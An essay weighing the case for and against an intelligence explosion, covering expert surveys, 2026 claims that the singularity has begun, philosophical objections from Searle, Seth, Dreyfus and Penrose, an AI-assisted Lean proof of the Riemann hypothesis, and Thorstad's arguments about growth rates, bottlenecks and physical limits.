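If the singularity were plain nonsense, we would expect specialists to say so, and some do. In a 2017 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, half thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was unlikely (24%) or "quite unlikely" (26%) to be broadly correct. Another 21% said the chances were about even, and 29% thought it likely (17%) or quite likely (12%).

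*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the median answer has stayed in the 41–60% band since 2016. A few hundred researchers answered the question in each of three rounds. The median researcher did not expect progress to accelerate rapidly, but gave the possibility substantial credence.

Opinion barely moved during years in which AI changed a great deal, perhaps because the question was conditional. It asked what would follow if AI systems did nearly all research and development, and a researcher can become much more confident that they will without changing their mind about what happens next. The latest round also came before AI systems could do much research.

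More recently, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research, and 20 named such automation as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about when and how fast it might happen. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

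These researchers were not a representative sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through recommendations from earlier participants. People who think the subject is nonsense were probably less likely to spend an hour discussing it. The interviews show that serious researchers hold the view, but we can't use them to estimate how many do.

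Expertise in AI may not settle the matter. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that prominent disputes about AI's future are mostly philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, and only secondarily about the technology. If so, a researcher who knows exactly how a model works has no special authority on whether progress will become explosive. That is a good reason not to treat the surveys as measuring how likely a singularity is. They are better evidence against the charge that the idea is absurd, because people who build these systems would be well placed to spot an obvious technical mistake.

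The idea of an intelligence explosion has become respectable. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, helped write *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), as did Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic. The title treats the explosion as a possibility worth preparing for, not as a fact.

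### Has it already begun?

In October 2026, a month after that paper appeared, Clark told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects several such announcements. Elon Musk said in January that "we have entered the singularity". Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, wrote to investors in August that the world had entered it on January 1st. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and placed humanity in its "foothills".

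These statements are a useful test of whether the word still means anything, since a claim that nothing could make false has no content. The answer depends on the definition:

| What "singularity" means | What would make "it has begun" false | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines are as far above humans as humans are above mice | The best machines are not that far ahead | False |
| Machines design ever better successors without human help | People still do essential parts of the work | False |
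| AI makes technological progress ten times as fast | Progress in most fields speeds up by less than that | Nobody has shown such a speed-up |
| AI drives change faster than people can keep up | Specialists can still follow what AI produces | True in parts of mathematics, unclear elsewhere |

Clark quoted Vinge as defining the singularity as the moment when AI accelerates science to a pace that humans will struggle to follow. There is some evidence of this in mathematics. Kahn reports that the 722 papers OpenAI published in October addressed more than 370 open problems, and that mathematicians may need months or years to work through the proofs. But this definition requires much less than an intelligence explosion, because people could struggle to follow the output of a machine that never designs a better one. So Clark could consistently say that the singularity has begun while treating an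 intelligence explosion as a "what if".

The Collisons admitted that the term is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked", but they gave figures. From January 2026, the number of companies incorporating through Stripe more than doubled, sign-ups rose by 50%, and the median new business earned 50% more than the median new business from 2025 had at the same stage. These figures could have turned out otherwise, so the claim that business changed is testable. But they are weak evidence of a singularity, since the pandemic caused Americans to file about 50% more applications to start businesses in 2021 than in 2019.

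Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is the hardest to interpret. In July 2026 he said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explains the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself and so bring about rapid progress. Altman also described the change as part of one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. On that view, it is hard to see why any one date for the singularity would be more correct than another.

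By December he was describing the singularity as still to come. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he told another podcast that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". If he meant the same thing both times, at least one of the statements was wrong. He also said he was not very confident that people could "push the button" on full recursive self-improvement without anything going wrong, and called for limits on how fast and how far it may go. This implies that full recursive self-improvement has not yet started, so his December statement is more accurate by ABC's definition.

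## Naturalists who doubt that a program can match a mind

Some philosophers and scientists accept that the mind is part of nature but doubt that computers will equal it. Naturalism doesn't imply that a program can do everything nature does. The stomach, for example, is natural, but no program digests food. If these doubters are right, Chalmers's emulation argument fails, at least for emulations that run on computers.

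In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), the physicist Roger Penrose distinguishes two kinds of doubt. Some people think a computer could behave exactly as we do without being conscious. Others, including Penrose, think it could not even behave as we do. Only the second view counts against a singularity, which does not require machines to feel or understand anything.

### The Chinese room

John Searle (1932–2025), a philosopher at Berkeley, published the best-known argument against thinking computers in 1980. He imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He knows no Chinese, but the instructions tell him which characters to send back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

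1. If running a program is enough for understanding, then there is a program for Chinese that makes anything that runs it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without understanding Chinese.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

Searle argues that a program works only with the shapes of symbols, and that nobody can learn what symbols mean from their shapes alone. Neural networks do not avoid this problem, in his view, because an ordinary symbol-manipulating computer can carry out any computation they can.

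The most common reply is that Searle is only the processor in a larger system, and that the whole system, including the instructions and the stored data, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the instructions and the data and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The philosopher David Cole has a good response to this. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not be about Searle's height or breakfast, because his memories and opinions play no part in producing them. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone else, whose mind the running program creates, and we can't learn anything about that mind from Searle's ignorance of Chinese. The argument shows that Searle hasn't ruled out such a mind, though it doesn't show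 that one exists.

We also have little reason to trust our intuitions about the room, because Searle's description makes the job sound much smaller than it is. A large language model can need a trillion arithmetic operations to produce one word. A man doing one operation per second would take more than 30,000 years to produce that word.

In another reply, critics grant that a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but propose putting it in a robot with cameras and arms so that it can connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers. Searle thought this would only give the man in the room more symbols to shuffle, since the camera's signals also reach the program as numbers.

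Searle held that processes in the brain cause consciousness, much as processes in the stomach cause digestion, a view he called biological naturalism. In a 1999 review of a book by Kurzweil for The New York Review of Books, he described the brain as a biological machine and saw no objection in principle to building a conscious machine from different materials. But he argued that such a machine would have to duplicate the brain's power to cause consciousness, which a simulation does not do, just as a perfect simulation of the stomach would not digest a pizza.

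### Sugar and silicon

Pigliucci, the philosopher who criticised both Kurzweil and Chalmers, makes the same kind of argument with photosynthesis. A computer can simulate every chemical step by which a leaf makes sugar, but it will not make any sugar. In the comments under his post on Kurzweil, he adds that he is suspicious of substrate independence. Silicon has a much more limited chemistry than carbon, so it is far from obvious that silicon-based life is possible. He thinks the same caution applies to silicon-based minds, though he doesn't claim that they are impossible.

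How well the analogy works depends on what a mind produces. Simulating photosynthesis makes no sugar, because sugar is a physical substance. But a simulated calculator can add 2 and 3 and get 5, and a simulated chess player can beat a real opponent. When the product is information, a good enough simulation produces it. A design for a better computer is information, so in this respect designing is more like adding than like photosynthesis. Consciousness could still be more like sugar, but the analogy can't settle that, because it works for consciousness only if consciousness depends on what a mind is made of, which is the point in dispute.

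In his post for the IEET, Pigliucci also suggests that human intelligence may not be algorithmic, at least not in the way computer programs are, which would limit what machines can do. As evidence, he says that computers had far exceeded the mind in power and speed without coming anywhere near intelligence. The claim about power was doubtful even then, since by Kurzweil's estimate no computer in 2010 had yet matched the brain's power. The argument is much weaker now that machines converse and write programs.

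### Seth on consciousness and life

The neuroscientist Anil Seth has given Searle's position a more detailed biological basis. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive. His case has four main steps:

1. Intelligence is a matter of doing things and consciousness a matter of experiencing them. We expect them to go together because they do in us.
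2. In a computer, the same program can run on different hardware. In a brain, we can't separate what a neuron does from what it is made of, because part of its activity consists in keeping itself alive.
3. The brain constantly predicts and regulates the state of the body, such as its temperature and heartbeat, and our emotions and our basic sense of being a self come from this regulation.
4. So consciousness probably requires a living body to regulate, and a digital computer has none.

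Seth concludes that AI is unlikely to become conscious on its current path, but that consciousness would become more plausible if engineers made AI more like a brain or a living thing.

In his best-known argument on the other side, Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that send the same signals to their neighbours. The person would still behave normally and say that nothing had changed. If the chips could not support consciousness, the person's experience would either vanish suddenly when a single neuron was replaced or fade without the person noticing. Chalmers finds both implausible, though he conceded in his 2012 reply to his critics that they are logically possible. Seth can answer that no chip could do everything a neuron does, because neurons also respond to chemicals and to their own metabolism. Chalmers can reply that the chip only has to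 copy whatever the neuron does that affects the rest of the brain.

Seth warns us not to assume that intelligence brings consciousness just because the two coincide in humans. The same warning applies to his own theory, which ties consciousness to life, because those two also coincide in every case we know. He tries to explain the connection through bodily regulation, and he may be right, but his account fits equally well with the view that life is only one way of becoming conscious.

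### Why a singularity does not need consciousness

If Searle and Seth are both right, a computer could still design a better computer without any experience of doing so, just as Deep Blue beat Kasparov without, in Searle's view, knowing that it was playing chess. Seth separates intelligence from consciousness at the start of his argument. Searle does so more explicitly in his review of Kurzweil's book, where he assumes for the sake of argument that computers will do everything Kurzweil predicts and calls these successes irrelevant to his questions about consciousness.

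Searle says that a calculator has no intelligence in the literal sense because it has no mental life. But he considers it "perfectly legitimate" to call a machine more intelligent than people when we mean that it produces better results. Chalmers's argument requires only this behavioural sense of the word.

Searle later drew a practical conclusion that his argument does not support. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes Searle's review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Searle denies there that superintelligent computers could rise up and kill us by themselves, because they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". But a chess program with no literal wish to win can still beat a human opponent. A reader commenting on *It's not Intelligence*, a Conscious Entities blog post on similar claims, points out that Searle's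 argument sets no limit on how convincing an imitation of purpose could be. A machine that imitates a determined computer designer well enough will produce the same computers as a real one.

A sceptic could repair the argument by claiming that consciousness affects performance, so machines without it will always fail at some tasks. This is possible, since consciousness may have evolved because it is useful. The sceptic would then have to name the tasks, and machines would have to keep failing at them.

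### Dreyfus on skill

Hubert Dreyfus, Searle's colleague at Berkeley, did name some. He studied philosophers such as Martin Heidegger, who thought that we understand the world mainly by dealing with it and only secondarily by forming theories about it. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) and *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attacked two assumptions of early AI research: that the brain works like a digital computer, and that programmers can write down understanding as explicit rules. His argument goes like this:

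1. Beginners follow rules, but experts do not. A learner driver changes gear at a fixed speed, while an experienced driver does it by feel.
2. An expert sees immediately what matters in a situation. This ability comes from having a body, needs and a life among other people.
3. Rules cannot replace it, because we would need further rules to tell us when each rule applies, and so on without end.
4. So a program made of explicit rules will never match a skilled person.

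This was largely right about the AI of his time. Researchers spent decades writing rules for common sense, and their programs broke down as soon as something unexpected happened. But Dreyfus's argument is about rules that people write down, and today's systems learn from examples. Programmers give them rules for multiplying and adjusting numbers, but none for recognising a joke or a rhetorical question.

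Dreyfus recognised that neural networks avoided his original objection. In the 1992 edition of his book, he argued instead that a network would generalise from its examples as we do only if it shared our needs and emotions and had a body like ours. This claim has held up poorly, because chatbots without bodies now explain jokes and give sensible cooking advice. They also translate well between natural languages, which Dreyfus had listed as beyond the reach of programs. They learned to do this from text written by people with bodies, so Dreyfus might say that they have borrowed our sense of what matters, but even borrowed, it has been enough for most purposes.

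His view has held up much better for physical skills, at which robots still lag far behind people. But that may be because machines need practice in the physical world, not because they need to be alive. Clumsy robots could slow a singularity, because somebody has to build and maintain the chip factories, but they would not stop machines from writing better software.

### Systems that no mathematics can model

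Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a more general claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They regard the mind as part of the living body, so their objection is not about souls. It is about mathematics:

1. Computers can only run mathematical models.
2. To match human intelligence, a computer would need an adequate model of the system that produces it, which is the brain and body in their surroundings.
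3. This is a complex system, which means that its parts keep changing how they affect one another, its behaviour depends on its history and context, and it never settles into a stable pattern.
4. No mathematics can model such a system adequately. We can't write down and solve the right equations, and statistics from its past are a poor guide to its future.
5. So no computer will match human intelligence.

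Their point about statistics is serious, because a system that learns from past data can fail badly when the world changes, as many forecasting programs did at the beginning of the 2020 pandemic. But people's habits and expectations also failed them that spring, so this alone doesn't show that machines are less capable than people.

The second step is the weakest. A machine can do a job without containing a model of whatever did it before. Engineers built aeroplanes without modelling birds' muscles, and programmers built Deep Blue without modelling Kasparov's brain.

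Even an emulation of a brain would not have to meet the standard that Landgrebe and Smith set. It would need only to think as well as the original person, not to have the same thoughts in the same order. A real person would not do that either if we could run the same week twice with small differences. The atmosphere is a complex, chaotic system too, and nobody can predict the weather on a given day next year, but a climate model can still produce realistic weather, with storms and dry spells of the right kind and frequency.

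Landgrebe and Smith, to their credit, specified something machines would fail to do. In a 2019 paper, they argued that for mathematical reasons no computer could master human dialogue in its full generality. Six years later, the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then say which was human. When they told GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, to adopt a human persona, the judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. A five-minute chat doesn't test dialogue in its full generality, but people now hold long conversations with chatbots about almost anything, and the machines' remaining failures no longer look like the result of a mathematical barrier.

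### Penrose and Gödel

Penrose's argument would limit machines the most if it worked. It starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of proof so precise that a computer could list everything that follows from them. For any such system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement about whole numbers, G(F), that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F proved G(F), it would also prove the negation of G(F) and so contradict itself. Therefore, if F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F), and G(F) is true.

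Penrose, like the philosopher J. R. Lucas before him, applies this to mathematicians:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all the reasoning by which a mathematician can establish mathematical truths.
2. The mathematician can see that F is consistent.
3. She can therefore see that G(F) is true.
4. F cannot prove G(F), so she can establish something that F cannot.
5. This contradicts the supposition, so no formal system, and no computer, captures her reasoning.

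The usual reply is that she may not be able to see that F is consistent. Gödel's theorem shows only that G(F) is true if F is consistent, and F itself can prove that much. A system that captured everything a mathematician can do might be so large and complicated that nobody could tell whether it contained a contradiction. Even experts miss contradictions, as the logician Gottlob Frege did. He had spent years on the foundations of arithmetic when Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 that his axioms were inconsistent.

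Penrose has another version of the argument, which Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, finds more interesting and more novel. The mathematician supposes that she is F, without having to inspect it. Because she trusts her own reasoning, she concludes that F together with this supposition proves only truths. She can then see that the Gödel statement of the enlarged system is true, although that system cannot prove it. Chalmers says the mistake is her trust in her own reasoning. If she claims to know for certain that it is sound, she can derive a contradiction from that claim alone, whether or not she is a computer. So the argument gives us a reason to doubt that we can be certain of our own soundness, rather than a reason to think that we are not computers.

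Penrose is still a naturalist about the brain. In *AI, Consciousness, Computation, and Physical Law* (2019), he maintains that conscious understanding is distinct from computation, but that a conscious brain's actions result from physical laws. He therefore thinks physics must contain a process no computer can simulate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have suggested that this process occurs in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons, where quantum states build up and then collapse. Most physicists and neuroscientists doubt this, partly because the brain is warm and wet. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that these states would break down within about a ten-trillionth of a second, while a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire.

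Chalmers replied to Bringsjord that even if Penrose is right about the brain, engineers might build machines that use the same physical process. Chalmers also pointed out in 2012 that an ordinary computer that could observe and manipulate such processes in nature might direct the construction of such a machine. He noted, too, that computability is a poor measure of intelligence. If mice, apes and Einstein all do only what a computer could do in principle, that limit allows a huge range of intelligence, and nobody has shown that humans are near the top.

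Penrose also drew a practical conclusion, that human beings would always be cleverer than computers. Patel (1995) interviewed him about it in *The ascendancy of man*. One of his examples was a chess position in which a wall of pawns kept White safe from a much stronger Black army, so that White could draw just by moving the king back and forth. Deep Thought, the predecessor of Deep Blue, used one of the pawns to capture a rook, which opened the wall, and it lost. Penrose took the blunder to show that the machine did not understand what a wall was. The blunder did reveal a weakness in the program, but no human has beaten the best chess programs in a serious match for about twenty years, so they can win without whatever they still lack.

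### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

Mathematics is a better test of Penrose's prediction, because it is where he thought human insight was clearest. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had been unable to prove it since 1859. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

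The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers checked within a day that the formal statement matched the hypothesis, that the code ran without errors and proved exactly that statement, and that each step was valid. They checked the steps with several independent programs written in different languages. So the theorem is true, and the remaining question is how much of the credit belongs to the machine.

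A defender of Penrose could say that Alpöge supplied the insight and Claude the labour. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres 2026) summarises reports that Alpöge guided Claude repeatedly for months, and that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. People did contribute a great deal, but Alpöge himself wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Golden 2026, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*). Torres also reports that most of the results OpenAI had released in October came from a single prompt, which leaves little room for human guidance.

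The machine also cannot have tried every combination of symbols. Even if each line of the proof had offered only two choices, there would have been 2 to the power of 17 million possible proofs, a number with more than five million digits. Something steered the search toward promising steps. If "insight" means the ability to steer a search this way, the machine had some. If it means a conscious experience of understanding, we don't know whether the machine had any, but then insight isn't necessary for finding proofs.

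Penrose's practical prediction has therefore failed in mathematics, where it should have been safest. The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. That may go a little too far, given Alpöge's role, but it is now very hard to argue that people will always be cleverer than computers at mathematics.

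The proof doesn't affect Penrose's claim about Gödel. Gödel's theorem implies only that each consistent system leaves some truths unproved. It never ruled out a computer proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which turned out not to be one of those truths. In principle, a program that listed every possible Lean proof in order of length would have found a proof eventually, although the universe would have ended long before then. Penrose can still maintain that people recognise some truths that no computer could ever establish. The argument against that claim is the logical one, that we can't be certain of our own consistency.

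Two of the programs that the volunteers used to check the proof, for example, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one. But that guarantee assumes set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. Gödel's work would lead us to expect such an assumption, since a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Mathematicians trust set theory because it is plausible and because nobody has found a contradiction in more than a century of use, not because they have an infallible insight into it. A machine could trust it for the same reasons.

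The result is a weaker test of the other sceptics' views. Landgrebe and Smith can say that mathematics, with its fixed rules, isn't the kind of changing system they had in mind, and Dreyfus always expected computers to do better in formal subjects than in everyday life. Williams similarly suggests that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. For Dreyfus, and for Landgrebe and Smith, ordinary conversation is the more important evidence, and it also counts against their views. A machine that was good at mathematics but poor at everyday tasks could still contribute to an intelligence explosion, because much of the work of improving AI is mathematics and programming.

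Some philosophers now object that the machine did not really produce a proof. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that people should be able to share and understand a proof, and that the AI proofs do not give anyone this understanding. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told Golden that he did not yet understand the proof, although he thought a proof that satisfied the computer would very probably satisfy him too. A written version would run to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had first said more than 250,000, then admitted that this was a joke.

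De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians want more than assurance that a result is true. But the understanding they find missing is in human readers, and a singularity does not require it. If a machine designs a faster chip or a better learning algorithm, engineers can test and use it without knowing why it works.

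## The case that machine intelligence will not grow explosively

A person can believe that engineers will build a machine as intelligent as a human, and later a more intelligent one, and still deny that an intelligence explosion will follow. On this view, improvements get harder to find, so growth will not become explosive even when machines improve other machines. The view does not depend on a theory of consciousness or on any limit to what programs can do.

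The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed version of this case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but disputes that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was many times ours. He gives five reasons for doubt: extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, good ideas get harder to find, one bottleneck can hold up a whole process, physical resources run out, and ability grows more slowly than computing power. He thinks these reasons put the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion, and that their best arguments don't meet it, but he doesn't conclude that an explosion is impossible.

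### How fast counts as explosive

Even exponential growth can be too slow to count as an explosion. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would still take 20 years, so most models of an intelligence explosion use hyperbolic growth.

The best known is in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It starts from a ratio:

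rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further unit of improvement requires. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, labels the equation "true by definition", so we can't use it to predict anything until we specify how the two quantities change. Bostrom expects effort to rise, at first because a promising machine attracts money and researchers, and later because the machine does most of the work. The crossover is his name for the point where the machine's contribution overtakes everyone else's.

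His example curve works like this:

1. Before the crossover, people put in a constant effort, c, and the system's intelligence, I, doubles every 18 months.
2. Each doubling is a bigger absolute gain than the last, for the same effort, so recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I. This gives dI/dt = cI.
3. At the crossover the machine contributes as much as people do. Total effort is now c + I, so dI/dt = (c + I)I.
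4. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, the one after it less than five, and the one after that less than three. Intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and at 18 months the curve reaches infinity.

Bostrom offers this as an illustration and says physical limits would interrupt it, but it shows how much depends on recalcitrance. Suppose the machine supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, which starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of 50% a year.

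| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Years to reach 2 | Years to reach 10 | Years to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls in proportion | 1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| stays constant | 1.4 | 4.6 | 13.8 |
| rises with its square root | 1.7 | 8.6 | 122 |
| rises in proportion | 2 | 18 | 1,998 |

The first doubling takes between one and two years in every row, so we could learn very little from watching it. The last row is the case Benthall (2017) puts to Bostrom in *Don't Fear the Reaper*. If the machine makes the easy improvements first and recalcitrance rises as fast as intelligence, growth is linear. Benthall is wrong to add that Bostrom never considers rising recalcitrance. Bostrom allows that it might rise slightly and thinks growing effort could outweigh the rise.

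### A forecast of infinite people

Thorstad thinks long-lasting hyperbolic growth is an extraordinary claim, meaning an implausible one that needs strong evidence before anyone should believe it. He finds it implausible because rapid growth so often flattens out. As a caution, he cites a 1960 forecast by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who fitted a hyperbolic curve to estimates of world population over two thousand years. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

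| Year | Von Foerster's curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

For the thirty years up to 1990, the real population was slightly ahead of the forecast curve. But the annual growth rate had peaked in the 1960s and was well below that peak by 1990. This was hard to see in the totals, because a quantity can keep rising steeply for decades after its growth rate begins to fall.

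Population growth slowed mainly because people in richer and better educated societies chose to have fewer children, not because food ran out. This weakens the comparison with AI, because parents who could feed ten children may want only two, while a company will run another copy of a useful program whenever the copy earns more than it costs. The case is still a good reason to ask what drives a growth curve before extending it.

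Accelerating growth is fairly ordinary in history, but acceleration within months or a few years is very unusual. Readers argued about this in the comments on *Summary* (Harris 2024), a short version of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research group Epoch AI, wrote that accelerating growth had been the norm for most of human history. Thorstad called the suggestion "deeply misleading" because the fastest sustained growth we have ever seen is exponential. Sevilla is right about the long run, since the world economy grew by well under 0.1% a year for most of the past few thousand years and grows by about 3% now. But the rate stopped rising around 1970, and its earlier rise took centuries.

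Another reader complained that Thorstad doesn't make clear what evidence would satisfy him, short of the explosion itself. Anyone who argues from the burden of proof faces this problem. Thorstad could reasonably ask for measurements of how quickly AI research is getting harder, which researchers have begun to make.

### Turing and the Library of Congress

Thorstad then examines the evidence for the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers supported by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single data point from a favourable moment, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries in computing. A sceptic can accept that returns were high in 1936 and expect them to fall later.

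He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, yet they designed no computers. If we compare ability to design, it isn't obvious that Turing was only slightly above average. Perhaps a large difference between designers led to a large difference between designs, which would be unsurprising. Either way, the example is not evidence for sustained growth, and the thesis remains unsupported, though not refuted.

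Bostrom also suggests that recalcitrance may be low around the human level because a new machine could quickly read everything people have written, move to more or faster computers, or benefit from a single missing insight. Thorstad answers that the first two improvements are plausible but would soon be used up, and that the third only restates the hope of an explosion. He notes that humanity already has the Library of Congress and has made only limited gains from it.

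*Superintelligence 6* contains a sharper objection, which is that a machine that reads very fast would presumably have read most of the internet before it reached human level. The development of language models has since supported this objection. Developers used enormous computers to train the models on much of the public internet long before the models could do a researcher's work. Most of the resources that Bostrom hoped a human-level machine would find untapped are therefore already in use. The exception is that the computers used to train a large model can afterwards run a great many copies of it at once.

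### More computing power for a little more skill

In 1972 the best chip had 3,500 transistors, and in 2022 the best had 114 billion. Thorstad points out that if intelligence had risen in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which is hard to believe. He cites a 2022 study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who compared computing power with results in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power rose exponentially, but performance rose roughly in a straight line.

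The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam makes a similar point in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the journalist George Dvorsky. He argues that for a large class of problems, exponentially more computing power produces roughly linear progress.

Whether linear progress is slow depends on the scale used to measure it. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly, but the ratio of its score to a fixed opponent's grows tenfold each decade. Weather forecasting differs because small errors in today's measurements grow exponentially, so each extra day of forecast is harder than the one before, and would be for a superintelligence too.

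Thorstad invites his critics to name a measure of ability that has grown exponentially. In 2025 the research organisation METR published one. It timed how long software tasks take skilled people and found that the length of task AI systems could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That length therefore grew a little more than threefold each year, while developers increased the computing power used to train leading models four- or fivefold a year. By this measure, ability grew more slowly than computing power, as Thorstad says, but it still grew exponentially. However, a ten-hour task may not be ten times as hard as a one-hour task, and any scale of ability can be disputed.

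### How high the ceiling is

Every growth process meets physical limits. Thorstad's example is Moore's law. Densely packed transistors overheat, a new chip factory costs billions of dollars, and quantum effects interfere with very small components. He expects any route to better AI to meet similar obstacles, and growth to slow at least while engineers look for ways around them.

Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot and later founded a company to study the brain, drew a stronger conclusion in IEEE Spectrum in 2008. He imagined a computer that could design faster computers. It would speed up progress for a while, he argued, but computers can only get so large and fast, so we would end up in the same place as without it, only sooner.

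This is true if people would have reached those limits anyway. But believers in a singularity mainly predict that machines will reach them sooner. If machines did five centuries of work in ten years, it would be little comfort that our descendants would eventually have done the same work. It also matters where the limits lie.

In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. An Nvidia H100 processor uses about 7 × 10^-13 joules for each arithmetic operation. Assuming, as a rough estimate, that each operation erases a thousand bits, the processor uses over 200,000 times the minimum energy. A data centre running at that minimum on one gigawatt, about the output of a large power station, could perform 3 × 10^26 operations per second. That is about three times the combined capacity of ten billion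 human brains, by Kurzweil's estimate.

The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a more distant limit in 2000. Quantum mechanics restricts how fast a system with a given energy can change from one state to another. If all the mass of a one-kilogram computer counted as energy, it could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations per second, more than 10^30 times Kurzweil's estimate for a brain. No one could build or use such a machine, which would resemble a nuclear explosion.

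These ceilings rule out unlimited growth but leave room for a very large rise, which is all that Dvorsky defended against Naam. Thorstad can fairly answer that there is less room than it seems. A 200,000-fold increase is fewer than 18 doublings, and chips went through about 25 between 1972 and 2022. If each doubling adds only a little skill, more efficient operations may not produce a superintelligence without better algorithms and more machines.

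Benthall looks for limits in thinking itself. He treats intelligence as prediction and lists four ways to predict better:

- Calculate more accurately. No system can do better than a perfect calculation.
- Calculate faster. The hardware sets a maximum.
- Start from better assumptions. A system cannot improve these intelligently without evidence, since evidence is what would tell it which are better.
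- Collect better data. This has no known limit, but the system has to get the data from the world.

He concludes that a machine can't become superintelligent just by rewriting its own program, and would also need better hardware and data. That seems right for a machine that can't get either, but AI companies keep buying new chips and collecting new data. The limit on accuracy may also hardly matter, because a perfect calculation may be far beyond any existing machine.

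### One slow step

Suppose a research project takes ten months, nine of thinking and one of waiting for an experiment. If machines think ten times as fast, the project takes 1.9 months. If they think a thousand times as fast, it takes just over one month, and no further increase in their speed can bring it below one month. When a tenth of a process cannot be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast.

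Thorstad takes this argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and his colleagues. He lists many steps that might be hard to improve: mining materials, building factories, generating electricity, and refining algorithms that may already be close to the best possible. Kelly, who criticized Kurzweil's chart, similarly thinks that slower processes would soon limit what faster thought could achieve.

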